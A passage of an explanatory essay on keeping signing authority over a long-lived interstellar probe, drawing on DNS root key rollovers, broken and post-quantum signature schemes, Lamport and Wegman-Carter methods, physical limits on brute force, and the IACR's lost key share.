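A probe could keep working through many changes of custodian at home without an update, which is a large advantage if governments there rise and fall every few centuries. For the same reason, it could not tell if a usurper had captured the key, even if people at home announced each change of custodian in a signed message, because the usurper could sign one too.

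### How a rollover works

ICANN can't visit every resolver to install a new key. RFC 5011, an internet standard, lets resolvers learn the new key from the old one without human help. The current rollover shows the steps:

1. On 11 January 2025 IANA added the new key to the root's list of keys, and the keepers signed the list with the old key.
2. Resolvers that trusted the old key checked the signature, noted the new key and started a timer.
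3. A resolver that kept seeing the new key in validly signed lists for 30 days added it to the keys it trusted. From about 10 February 2025 most resolvers trusted both keys.
4. On 11 October 2026 the root switched to lists signed with the new key alone. The old key stayed in the list.
5. On 11 January 2027 IANA plans to publish the old key with a mark that revokes it, and resolvers should then stop trusting it. The old key is due to leave the list on 22 March, and IANA has scheduled a ceremony to delete its private half on 29 April.

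The 30-day wait protects against a thief who steals the current private key and uses it to introduce his own. Each time a resolver sees a validly signed list without the thief's key, it restarts the timer. As Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes, the thief would need to control what resolvers see for over a month.

A waiting period would suit a probe even better than it suits a resolver, because distance doesn't lengthen the wait. Suppose a thief at home sends a false key, and fifty years later people at home discover the theft and send a correction. Both messages travel at the speed of light, so a probe at rest in Andromeda receives them 2.5 million years after they were sent, still fifty years apart. The wait has to cover only the time people at home take to notice the theft. A probe flying away at 0.99c would have to measure the wait by dates at home, because the messages would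 arrive about 700 years apart on its own clock.

Even after home notices the theft, the thief can keep signing lists that leave out home's new key. Home can do the same to the thief's new key, so each side can keep restarting the other's timer and neither new key is accepted. Home can avoid this if the probe already trusts a standby key, kept somewhere the thief has not reached. It can then revoke the stolen key and use the standby key instead. IANA plans to publish each future root key about two years before it is due to take over, partly so that it can bring a rollover forward in an emergency.

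### The rollovers of 2018 and 2026

ICANN had planned the first rollover for October 2017. Shortly before it, some resolvers began using a new feature to report which root keys they trusted, and the reports made little sense. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), some resolvers reported trusting keys that the root had never used, and others seemed to have the new key one moment and only the old one the next. ICANN postponed the change for a year, and engineers contacted software developers who had not added the new key to their code and operators who apparently were not using it. The rollover went ahead on 11 October 2018, and ICANN reported minimal disruption, far below the level at which it would have considered going back to the old key.

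The second rollover took place on schedule. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, reports that ICANN announced on 15 October that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. The German newsletter Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no known major disruption in the first days, but it found a few problems reported on user forums. One administrator said that mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, so email had piled up. An ASUS router owner reported that the device's built-in software had only the old key.

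Even on Earth, nobody could be sure beforehand how many machines were ready for the new key. Wessels and Arends found that over 95% of the resolvers sending reports had adopted it after some 500 days. Huston tried to count users instead, by having online advertisements run test lookups on their computers. In April 2026 fewer than 20% of users behind checking resolvers appeared to have the new key. Huston thought this improbable and partly blamed the test, which relies on an error code that prompts a computer to try another resolver. The mild outcome in October suggests his doubt was justified.

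The decision in 2017 to postpone replacing the root key depended on feedback, though the feedback was poor. Senders at home could not wait for such reports from probes in Andromeda. They would have to keep sending each new key long enough to reach the probe that listens least often, and they would not learn in time whether it had arrived.

### Computers that miss a rollover

Suppose a resolver that trusts only the 2017 key is offline from December 2024 until April 2027. By then the root's list of keys will contain only the 2024 key and carry only that key's signature, so the resolver will reject the list and every signed answer that depends on it. If the resolver comes back online in February 2027 instead, it will find the old key's revocation, drop the key and have no trusted key left. Neither failure involves a malfunction. The resolver missed the months when the old key signed the list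 containing the new one, and it cannot use a retired key to authenticate its replacement.

Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* warns that even an online resolver can lose its saved record of the new key during an update or a move to another machine. Wessels and Arends report that about 3.5% of the resolvers sending reports in 2026 still had the key that IANA revoked in 2019, and Huston suspects that software packaged with outdated keys is partly responsible. A self-replicating probe would have to give each copy its current keys as well as its counter, or the copy would trust whatever key was current at launch.

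If a resolver misses the change of root key, its owner can install the new key by hand, or download it from IANA and check it against a separate set of certificates. A probe has nobody to do this, but its makers could give it a similar backup by loading a second root key held by a different institution.

The probe could also accept old links late. The signatures on the root's key lists expire after a few weeks, so a resolver that has been offline for years can't use them to catch up. Home could instead give its rollover signatures no expiry date and attach the whole series to every title decision. At the root key's present size, each link needs about 256 bytes for the new key and 256 for the signature on it, so 100,000 links would take about 51 megabytes. A probe that had heard nothing for a million years could then check each link in turn to reach the current key.

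The drawback is that the probe must accept signatures from keys that home retired long ago, and a thief with one of those keys could sign a false branch. The keepers therefore have to destroy each private key soon after retirement. IANA's agendas show how the keepers of the internet's first root key did this. They erased the original modules in 2016, rehearsed the destruction of one in 2018, and in 2019 deleted the key at both sites and destroyed the modules. These steps greatly reduce the risk, but they can't prove that nobody made another copy.

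### A chain of 100,000 keys

If home replaces its root key every ten years for a million years, it creates a chain of 100,000 links. Let p be the chance that someone compromises a given link without home noticing. If the links are independent, the chance that all n of them stay sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If p is 1 in 100,000 and n is 100,000, the chance that no link fails is about e⁻¹, or 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, home would have to cut the risk per link to about 1 in 10 million.

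Nobody has evidence that the risk of the root key being stolen is as low as 1 in 100,000 per decade. IANA (2026) reports that the key's custody has passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception. Even if each annual audit would have caught any theft, sixteen clean years are compatible with a risk as high as 17% a year, because a key facing that risk would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of going sixteen years without being stolen. By the same standard, supporting the lower figure would take about three million clean years.

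The risks to real links would not be independent, which could make the chain more or less secure. If compromises come in runs of ten links, because a corrupt official stays in post for a century, the same average risk per link gives about 0.1 expected runs instead of one expected theft, and the chain has about a 90% chance of staying sound. But a flaw in a type of module that every site uses could raise the average risk without anyone knowing.

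The 37% figure also depends on every compromise being fatal, which is too pessimistic for a probe that keeps up with key changes. Once such a probe has moved to the next genuine key and dropped the old one, a thief who steals the old key can't use it to deceive the probe. The figure is more accurate for a probe that receives the whole chain of keys at once after a long silence, since a theft at any point in the chain could have produced a false branch.

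### Other ways to manage the root key

Home could avoid the chain of signatures by never replacing the key, so no probe could miss a rollover. However, an attacker would have a million years to break or steal the key, and if he succeeded, home would have no later key with which to shut him out. The keepers could not destroy the key while a title decision was still to come, and they would have to keep moving it to new hardware. The root's keepers abandoned a replacement key they had generated in 2023 because the modules holding it had reached the end of their maker's support and the key would have outlived them. If modules last about ten years, a permanent key would need 100,000 moves to new ones, and each move would give a thief a chance to copy it.

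Another option is to generate all the keys at the start and load a list of the public halves before launch. The list for a million years would occupy about 26 megabytes. Every key on it has the builders' direct approval, so a thief who steals one cannot use it to introduce another. But the keepers at home would have to store 100,000 private keys, some for a few years and the last for a million. That is about 50 billion key-years of storage, compared with roughly one million if the keepers make each key when they need it. If they stored the keys together, a thief could take all the remaining ones in one burglary. The probe would also need a way to determine which key was current, either a clock or a rule that using a later key cancels all earlier ones. Under that rule, a thief with the last key could cancel all the others.

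Home could also replace the key only when it had a reason to, such as a suspected theft or a weakening signature scheme. With one change every thousand years, the chain would have 1,000 links, and a failure risk of 1 in 100,000 per link would give it a 99% chance of staying sound. This improves the odds only if the risk comes from changing keys. If it comes from storing them, at one in a million a year, a key kept for a thousand years carries a hundred times the risk of one kept for ten, and the chance is again 37%. At that rate, a permanent key or the last key on a preloaded list would be no safer.

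Keepers who rarely replace a key also get out of practice. Huston recommends regular changes partly for this reason, and IANA gives a similar reason for its plan to change the root key every three years. But each of the first two root keys was used for signing for about eight years. A probe's design should therefore not depend on a fixed timetable for key changes, even if its keepers on Earth intend to keep one.

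| Policy | Private keys to guard | Backup and destruction | What an undetected theft allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every ten years | One or two at a time | New backups each decade; 100,000 old keys to destroy | Control of any probe that still trusts the stolen key |
| Never replace | One, for a million years | Endless copying to new hardware; no destruction until the last title decision | Permanent control of every probe |
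| Load a list before launch | 100,000 at launch, one fewer each decade | Backups of every unused key, copied again and again; one key to destroy each decade | False orders during one key's term, if the probe keeps time and the keys are stored apart |
| Replace when needed | One active key and a few standby keys | Backups kept for centuries; few keys to destroy | Control of any probe that still trusts the stolen key, perhaps for centuries |

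The best approach for a probe seems to be replacing keys when needed, with a few standby keys that the builders load before launch and separate institutions hold. The standby keys let operators at home recover from a theft, and there are few enough to guard and back up properly. The operators should still rehearse replacements on test machines that the real keys do not control, and test each new key and its backups before destroying the old private key. ICANN could have reversed the 2018 rollover only because it still had the old key.

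A rollover under RFC 5011 delivers a new key but not the software needed to use it. Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to generate the next root key in 2027 for a different signature scheme, ECDSA, and to retire the present RSA key in 2029. Resolvers can use the new key only if their software already supports ECDSA. If home switched to a signature scheme invented after a probe's launch, the probe would have to receive the software for checking those signatures as well as the new key.

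## Signature schemes that broke and schemes that might last

The root key is worthless once anyone can forge signatures under its scheme, however carefully home guards it. Cryptographers judge a scheme by how much computation the best known attack needs, and occasionally someone finds an attack that needs billions of times less. RSA, the oldest signature scheme in wide use, dates from 1977, so it has resisted forgery for less than fifty years. A probe bound for Andromeda would need a scheme that holds for about fifty thousand times as long, or a way to move to new schemes before the old ones fail.

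### How four schemes failed

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest published MD5, a hash function with 128-bit outputs, in 1992. An attacker should have to try about 2⁶⁴ messages to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same hash. In 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang found collisions in about an hour on a large server, and a laptop can now find one in less than a second.

To exploit a collision, a forger must prepare both documents himself, persuade the key holder to sign the harmless one, and then attach that signature to the other. In 2008 an international group did this to a commercial certificate authority, using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. They bought an ordinary website certificate whose signature was also valid for a second certificate, which let them vouch for any site on the internet. The attack worked because the authority numbered its certificates in sequence, so the group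 could predict the exact text it would sign.

The equivalent risk for a probe is that a clerk drafts a title decision and secretly keeps a second version with the same hash. Key holders can largely prevent this by adding a long random number of their own to the start of each decision before signing it.

SHA-1 lasted longer. According to Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023), it dates from 1995 and was the last major hash function to suffer a big break. Wang's team published a theoretical attack in 2005, but Google and a Dutch research institute didn't produce the first collision until 2017. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin spent about $75,000 on rented computing to make two documents with different beginnings and the same hash, which is what a forger usually needs.

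Rainbow and SIKE were candidates for post-quantum standards, which are intended to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Rainbow, a signature scheme based on systems of quadratic equations, had reached the final round of a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM in Zurich, showed how to work out a private key of the smallest proposed size over a weekend. SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key using maps between elliptic curves. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered its secrets using a theorem published in 1997, fourteen years before the design they were attacking. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a report by the AI company Anthropic, gives the attack's running time as an hour on a laptop.

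| Scheme | Introduced | First practical attack | Age | Cost of that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1992 | 2004 | 12 years | About an hour on a large server |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2017 | 22 years | 6,500 processor-years plus 110 graphics-card-years |
| Rainbow | 2005 | 2022 | 17 years | About 53 hours on a laptop |
| SIKE | 2011 | 2022 | 11 years | About an hour on a laptop |

These examples were chosen because they failed, so their ages don't show how long a typical scheme lasts. RSA still resists ordinary computers if its keys are long enough, and Cloudflare described SHA-2, the 2001 successor to SHA-1, as untouched in practice. The amount of warning before a failure may be more informative. Users of SHA-1 had twelve years between the theoretical attack and the first collision, but a single paper made SIKE useless when it had seemed sound. Even a few months' warning is useful on Earth,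 but a replacement sent to Andromeda at the first sign of trouble would arrive 2.5 million years later.

### Schemes and attacks in 2026

The best-known threat to today's signatures is Shor's algorithm, a 1994 method that a large quantum computer could use to factor RSA's numbers. The algorithm would also defeat elliptic-curve signatures, including ECDSA, which ICANN plans to adopt for the internet's root. The computer would need logical qubits, which are reliable units of quantum memory, each built from many error-prone physical qubits.

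The estimated number of qubits needed for such an attack has fallen quickly. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists an older estimate that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. A 2025 design needs fewer than a million. The Pinnacle design of 2026 needs fewer than 100,000, although *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that it would run for nearly a month and relies on wiring that may be very hard to build. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 3.14 days with 22,593 qubits of a type that suppresses one kind of error. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports a proposal to run Shor's algorithm on as few as 10,000 qubits made from single atoms.

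Elliptic curves look weaker still. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates that a common 256-bit curve could be broken in a few minutes with no more than 1,200 logical qubits, or fewer than half a million physical ones. The circuits are withheld, but a published proof shows that they have the claimed properties.

Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts 2026 hardware at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and, in separate experiments, up to about a hundred logical qubits. But designers of a custodial probe should treat both schemes as already broken, because engineers may build such a computer within decades and the probe's signatures would have to stay secure after that.

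NIST has published two replacement signature standards (Federal Register, 2024): ML-DSA, which uses lattices, and SLH-DSA, which uses only hash functions. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding an unusually short step between two points. In May 2026, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) still described the standard for a third scheme, the lattice-based FN-DSA, as forthcoming. That month NIST advanced nine further signature schemes to a third round of evaluation (NIST, 2026). American agencies have until the end of 2031 to change the signatures on their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

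HAWK, one of the nine, lasted about two more months. In July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. For HAWK-256, a small version published as a target for attackers, this cut the expected work of finding a private key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program should need about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). The two full-sized versions are still impractical to break, although the work for the smaller of them fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸. But making the keys long enough to restore the lost security would have removed much of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report, as ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports.

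HAWK had withstood two years of expert review. The model's work on it took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, supervised by someone who was not a lattice specialist. Years of human scrutiny may be weaker evidence of a scheme's strength than they used to seem. The same project also sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most common cipher, by a factor of at least 200. That attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The model improved on attacks against SHA-1, which was already broken, by less than a factor of ten.

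In a second result, released on 30 November, Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to find a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind the ML-DSA standard. A panel of independent cryptographers calculates in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that an attack using this algorithm on even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Other known attacks need vastly fewer and are already impractical.

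ML-DSA's lattices consist of blocks with a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes keys shorter and signing faster. Cryptographers had assumed that doubling the size of each block, n, would roughly double the exponent in an attacker's running time. Under the new algorithm, that time grows as n^(c log n) for some constant c, so doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent by only about a quarter. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change is more likely to introduce a mistake than to prevent an attack.

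A probe's designers would have to look further ahead. The review group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not enough to threaten real keys. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The company's other papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The same article quotes Justin Drake, a researcher for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as saying that the episode vindicates plans to use only hash-based signatures. Drake has a stake in those plans, but there is a strong argument for relying on as few mathematical assumptions as possible in a device that nobody can revisit.

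### Lamport's one-time signatures

Leslie Lamport, an American computer scientist, described a signature scheme in 1979 that needs only a hash function. A small version can reuse the toy hash from earlier, in which HOLD had the value 6, or 000110 in binary.

The signer picks twelve secret numbers and arranges them in six pairs, one for each binary digit. One number in each pair stands for 0 and the other for 1. She puts all twelve through a one-way function and loads the results onto the probe as the public key. To sign HOLD, she publishes the secrets for 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, one from each pair. The probe puts these six through the same function and checks that the results match the corresponding entries in the public key.

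A forger who wants to change HOLD to SELL needs the six secrets that match SELL's value, 15, which is 001111 in binary. He can take four of them from HOLD's signature, but he lacks the secrets for 1 in the third and sixth pairs. To find them, he would have to run the one-way function backwards.

The signer must not sign two different messages with the same key. If she signs both HOLD and SELL, she reveals both secrets in the third and sixth pairs, and anyone can combine the two signatures into one for 000111, or 7. That signature would also be valid for DESTROY, whose letters add up to 106, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33.

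A full-sized version uses a 256-bit hash and 256 pairs of 256-bit secrets. The public key holds 512 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 16,384 bytes, and the signature contains 256 secrets, or 8,192 bytes. At this size, signing a second message with the same key is a mistake, but forgery usually remains impractical. The hashes of two messages typically differ in about half of their 256 digits, so a forger still has to find a message whose hash matches the 128 digits they share, which takes about 2¹²⁸ tries. After three signatures, forgery takes about 2⁶⁴ tries, and after four only about 2³², which a laptop could manage in minutes.

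This restriction would rule out Lamport signatures for a website, but it hardly affects home. The instalment plan described earlier has about eleven distributions in ten billion years. Home would also need keys for corrections, revocations and software updates, but ten thousand keys should be plenty. The probe can store just a 32-byte hash of each public key, 320 kilobytes in all, and home can send with each signature the half of the public key that the probe can't compute from it. Home can also repeat a lost message any number of times, because signing the same words again with the same key reveals nothing new.

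The risk is losing track of which keys home has used. If the signing device fails and its keepers restore it from a backup made before the last title decision, it will reuse the key that signed that decision. Keepers can avoid this by skipping well ahead in the sequence of keys after every restoration. SLH-DSA avoids the problem by choosing among so many keys that an accidental repeat is very unlikely to matter, but its signatures are larger, between about 8 and 50 kilobytes, which a probe could easily handle. Hash-based private keys are also harder than RSA keys to divide among several holders.

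A Lamport signature is only as secure as its hash function, and hash functions do fail. MD5 and SHA-1 failed because researchers found collisions, which are pairs of different messages with the same hash. Nobody has found a practical way to run either function backwards, or to find a second message that matches the hash of a given one. For MD5, the best published attack on one-wayness still takes about 2¹²³ steps. If someone had added a random number to a decree in 1992 and signed it with MD5 and Lamport's method, a forger today probably could not transfer the signature to another decree. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only a third of a century.

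### Codes that unlimited computing cannot break

Every signature scheme would fail against an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could try private keys until one matched the public key. Around 1980, Mark Wegman and Larry Carter of IBM worked out how to make message authentication codes without this weakness.

Take the letters of HOLD as the numbers 8, 15, 12 and 4, and let home and the probe share two secret numbers, r = 3 and s = 5. The check value is

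8r⁴ + 15r³ + 12r² + 4r + s

with only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 37. The sum is 1,178, which leaves 31. An eavesdropper who sees HOLD and 31 learns nothing about r, because for every possible r exactly one value of s would give 31.

To replace HOLD with SELL, he has to guess how much the check value will change. The change is 11r⁴ − 10r³ + 8r. Because this expression has degree four, any guess is right for at most four of the 37 possible values of r. His chance of success is therefore at most 4/37, or about 11%, however fast his computer is.

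For a message of L blocks and a prime p, each attempt to forge has at most an L/p chance of success. A one-megabyte title decision has 65,536 blocks of 128 bits, so with a prime just above 2¹²⁸ the chance is 2⁻¹¹², or about 1 in 5 × 10³³. An attacker who made a trillion attempts a second for ten billion years would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of succeeding. With 256-bit blocks and a prime just above 2²⁵⁶, that chance would fall to about 1 in 10⁴³.

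Home and the probe can keep using the same r, but they need a new s for every message. If they used the same s for two messages, an eavesdropper could subtract one check value from the other and solve for r. Enough secrets for ten thousand messages would take up about 320 kilobytes.

The difficulty is keeping these secrets safe at both ends until the last title decision. A thief who copies them at home at any time can forge every later order, and the earlier objection to MACs, that a thief need only open one probe, still applies. Home also can't safely send new secrets by encrypted radio. Geihs, Karvelas and colleagues (2017) point out in *PROPYLA*, a design for long-term archives, that an attacker can record a message protected by ordinary encryption and keep it until he can break the encryption.

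Quantum key distribution might seem to solve that problem, because its security depends on quantum mechanics being correct and not on a hard mathematical problem. The sender transmits single photons, and anyone who measures them on the way disturbs them, which the sender and receiver can detect by comparing their results. Hippke (2021), in *Searching for interstellar quantum communications*, argues that photons could keep their quantum states over interstellar distances, because there is far less matter between nearby stars than in the air that experimenters have already sent them through.

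Quantum key distribution does not authenticate either end. An impostor between home and the probe could agree on a separate key with each, so the two ends must already be able to authenticate the notes they compare, usually with a Wegman-Carter code. The method can turn a small shared secret into a large one but can't create the first. The comparison also takes at least one round trip, about five million years for a probe in Andromeda.

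With mirrors one kilometre wide at both ends and light of one micrometre, fewer than one photon in 10²¹ would reach its target across 2.5 million light-years. A source emitting ten billion photons a second would therefore deliver about one every 10,000 years. Mirrors a thousand kilometres wide would raise this to about three a second, but the new secrets would still be stored in a probe that a thief could open.

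Secret codes are therefore more useful alongside signatures than in place of them. If a probe demanded both, an attacker would have to break the signatures and also open a probe to steal the secrets.

### Requiring several schemes at once

A probe could also require valid signatures under several unrelated schemes before accepting a title decision. The review group recommends such hybrids for ordinary systems. If three schemes each have an even chance of failing before the last decision, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in eight. For ten schemes it is about one in a thousand.

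Signatures under the largest versions of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and a 512-bit Lamport scheme would add about 87 kilobytes to an order, so size is no obstacle. It is harder to keep the schemes from failing together. Most schemes sign a hash of the message, so each should use a different hash function to prevent one collision from defeating them all.

Schemes can also be related in ways that are hard to judge. Rainbow was a more elaborate form of an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar. The older scheme survived the attack on Rainbow well enough for NIST to include it and three of its relatives among the nine candidates. Someone who combined all four would probably have less protection than four unrelated schemes would give. A general enough discovery might also break every public-key scheme at once. If the chance of that is 5%, no number of signatures can bring the risk of forgery below 5%,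 though a Wegman-Carter code still could.

Requiring every signature makes home more likely to lose control of the probe. Suppose a probe requires signatures from five schemes, and each scheme has a 10% chance of being broken and a separate 10% chance that home loses its private key. A forger succeeds only if all five schemes are broken, a 1 in 100,000 chance, but home can no longer give orders if it loses any of the keys, a 41% chance. If the probe accepts any three valid signatures out of five, both risks are just under 1%. That rule seems better over long periods, though a designer who feared forgery much more than losing control might require four.

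More checking code also means more bugs. A bug that makes one checker accept a bad signature does little harm, because the other checkers can still reject it. A bug that lets a malformed message take over the probe's computer is fatal no matter which checker has it, so each checker should run on separate hardware and pass on only a yes or no.

### The energy cost of guessing

Physics limits how many keys an attacker can try. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. In space far from any star, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. If each guess erases a single bit, trying all 2²⁵⁶ values of a 256-bit secret takes about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, roughly a quarter of what a hundred billion Suns would emit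 in ten billion years.

For a 512-bit secret, the energy required is about 3.5 × 10¹³¹ joules, while the mass-energy of the observable universe, including dark matter and dark energy, is about 3 × 10⁷¹ joules.

These figures apply to guessing a secret, but a forger may have an easier task. Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ tries. At the same energy per try, that requires 9 × 10¹⁵ joules, which the world's power stations generate in under an hour. The energy bound therefore doesn't rule out forgery by the dishonest clerk with two decrees unless the hash is longer.

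Grover's algorithm, a quantum method from 1996, weakens the bound in a similar way. It finds a 256-bit secret in about 2¹²⁸ steps, so the minimum energy again becomes trivial. But the steps have to follow one another, and dividing the search among a hundred machines makes it only ten times faster. Finishing within a billion years would take about 70 trillion quantum computers, each running 10¹⁵ steps a second. A civilisation that controlled a galaxy might well build that many. For a 512-bit secret it would need about 10⁹¹, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

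Landauer's limit also has an exception for reversible computers, which need not erase anything until they finish and could in principle make their guesses with almost no energy. Their speed is still limited, because a system with energy E can change its state at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. At that rate, a perfect reversible machine with a mass of about seven million tonnes, slightly more than the Great Pyramid of Giza, could run through 2²⁵⁶ states in a billion years. All the mass-energy in the observable universe would not be enough for 2⁵¹².

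An attacker who still has to erase bits can save energy by waiting for the universe to cool. As space expands, the background radiation should cool to about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero in a little over a trillion years. Each erasure would then take about 10³⁰ times less energy than it does now, which would help the attacker as much as shortening the secret by 100 bits. Guessing a 256-bit secret would take little energy, but guessing a 512-bit one would still take more than the observable universe contains.

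512-bit secrets and hashes appear safe from brute-force search on any timescale relevant to a title decision. Hashes of that length increase a Lamport public key to 65,536 bytes and its signature to 32,768, which is a minor drawback.

None of this limits an attacker who finds a mathematical shortcut. A 2,048-bit RSA key is easier to break than a 512-bit secret is to guess, despite being longer. The best attack on it with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. If each operation erased one bit, the attack would use about 37 megawatt-hours, a year's electricity for a dozen or so homes. The attack on SIKE took only an hour because it used a mathematical shortcut instead of guessing.

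Nobody has proved that a practical hash function is hard to run backwards, and widely held beliefs about hard problems can turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that a computer had checked the proof but outside experts had yet to review it. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* adds that Anthropic made the same claim and that the result does not directly break existing encryption. By the end of November, however, the review group was referring to new attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's result. These attacks are only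 slightly faster than exponential ones, but they run on ordinary computers.

### Renewing signatures before a scheme fails

Archivists can keep old signatures credible after their schemes fail by adding signed timestamps, a method Geihs and colleagues credit to Bayer and others. Suppose a land registry signed a deed with RSA in 2020. In 2030, while RSA is still sound, a timestamp service adds the date to the deed and its signature, then signs all three with SLH-DSA. By 2060, anyone with a quantum computer may be able to forge an RSA signature, but they can't forge the service's statement that this signature already existed in 2030. When SLH-DSA begins to look weak, another service adds a new signed timestamp. If the hash function is the weak part, the archive must hash the deed itself again with a stronger function, because a new signature on the old hash would also validate a different deed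 with the same hash.

A reader in 2100 starts with the outermost layer, which uses a scheme people still trust, and works inwards. The reader also has to know roughly when each older scheme failed, to check that each new layer was added before the scheme beneath it failed.

A probe has to work in the opposite direction, starting with the schemes its builders knew at launch. It can tell whether a newer scheme is sound and comes from home only by checking a signature made under an old one. If home renews a title decision with a scheme invented a thousand years after launch, a probe that has not already adopted that scheme can't verify the outer layer. As with a key rollover, the message introducing a new scheme has to arrive while the old one is still sound.

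The timing is much worse for a probe than for an archive. When the probe reaches Andromeda, its newest update is 2.5 million years old, and rival settlers there may have spent all that time studying the schemes it describes. Home can send improvements continuously, but each scheme has to withstand local attackers for 2.5 million years after home last examined it.

If the probe found a weakness in one of its signature schemes, or if someone showed it two different messages with the same hash, it could stop relying on that scheme without waiting for permission. Dropping a scheme is fairly safe while enough others remain, but adopting one is dangerous because a forger who has broken the old schemes can introduce his own.

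For a probe, it might be better if new schemes could only add to the signatures required and never replace the old ones. The review group advises designers to build systems in which they can replace a scheme quickly, which is sensible for computers on Earth. Under an add-only rule, a forger who broke the launch schemes could add a scheme to which he alone held the key, and home could never give a valid order again. But if the launch requirements included a Wegman-Carter code whose secrets he had not stolen, he still couldn't issue a title decision, and the galaxy's resources would stay unused.

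## How the cryptographers' election of 2025 lost a key share

Even with sound signature schemes, home needs people to hold the private keys, and anyone who holds a whole key can misuse or lose it. Dividing a key among several holders protects against a thief but gives home more ways to lose the key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for academic cryptographers, couldn't read the result of its 2025 election because a key share was lost.

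Members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) voted for three directors and four officers from 13 October to 14 November, according to its election page (IACR, 2025). They used Helios, an online system that encrypts the votes and lets outsiders check the count. Three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three shares to reveal the totals. After voting closed, two trustees supplied their shares, but the third had permanently lost his. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identifies him as the cryptographer Moti Yung.

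IACR attributed the loss to an honest mistake, voided the election and started a new one on 21 November with the same voters and candidates. It said any two of the three trustees could decrypt the new result, and that all three would get a written procedure. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the outgoing president, Michel Abdalla, replaced him.

The original rule was meant to stop two trustees from secretly decrypting the votes together. Heise's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers apparently considered this a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Their trustees had to keep the keys safe for only about a month.

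The new rule couldn't be used to decrypt the old votes, because members had already encrypted them under a key that needed all three shares. A probe launched with a rule requiring all three shares would have the same problem. If one holder lost a share, people at home could not sign an order relaxing the rule, since that order would need the missing share too. They also couldn't recall the probe and start over, as IACR could by asking its members to vote again.

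### Dividing a key

The simplest way to make every share necessary is to split the key into random numbers that add up to it. Home can instead use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, which allows the key to be recovered even if some shares are missing.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and computes f(x) = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Holder 1 gets 10, holder 2 gets 2 (the remainder of 13), and holder 3 gets 5 (the remainder of 16). The dealer gives nobody f(0), which is the key.

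Any two points determine the line:

- Holders 1 and 2 subtract 10 from 2 and get −8, which is the same as 3 after adding 11. That is the slope, and one step back from 10 gives 7.
- Holders 1 and 3 subtract 10 from 5 and get −5, or 6. This covers two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the key is 10 − 3 = 7.
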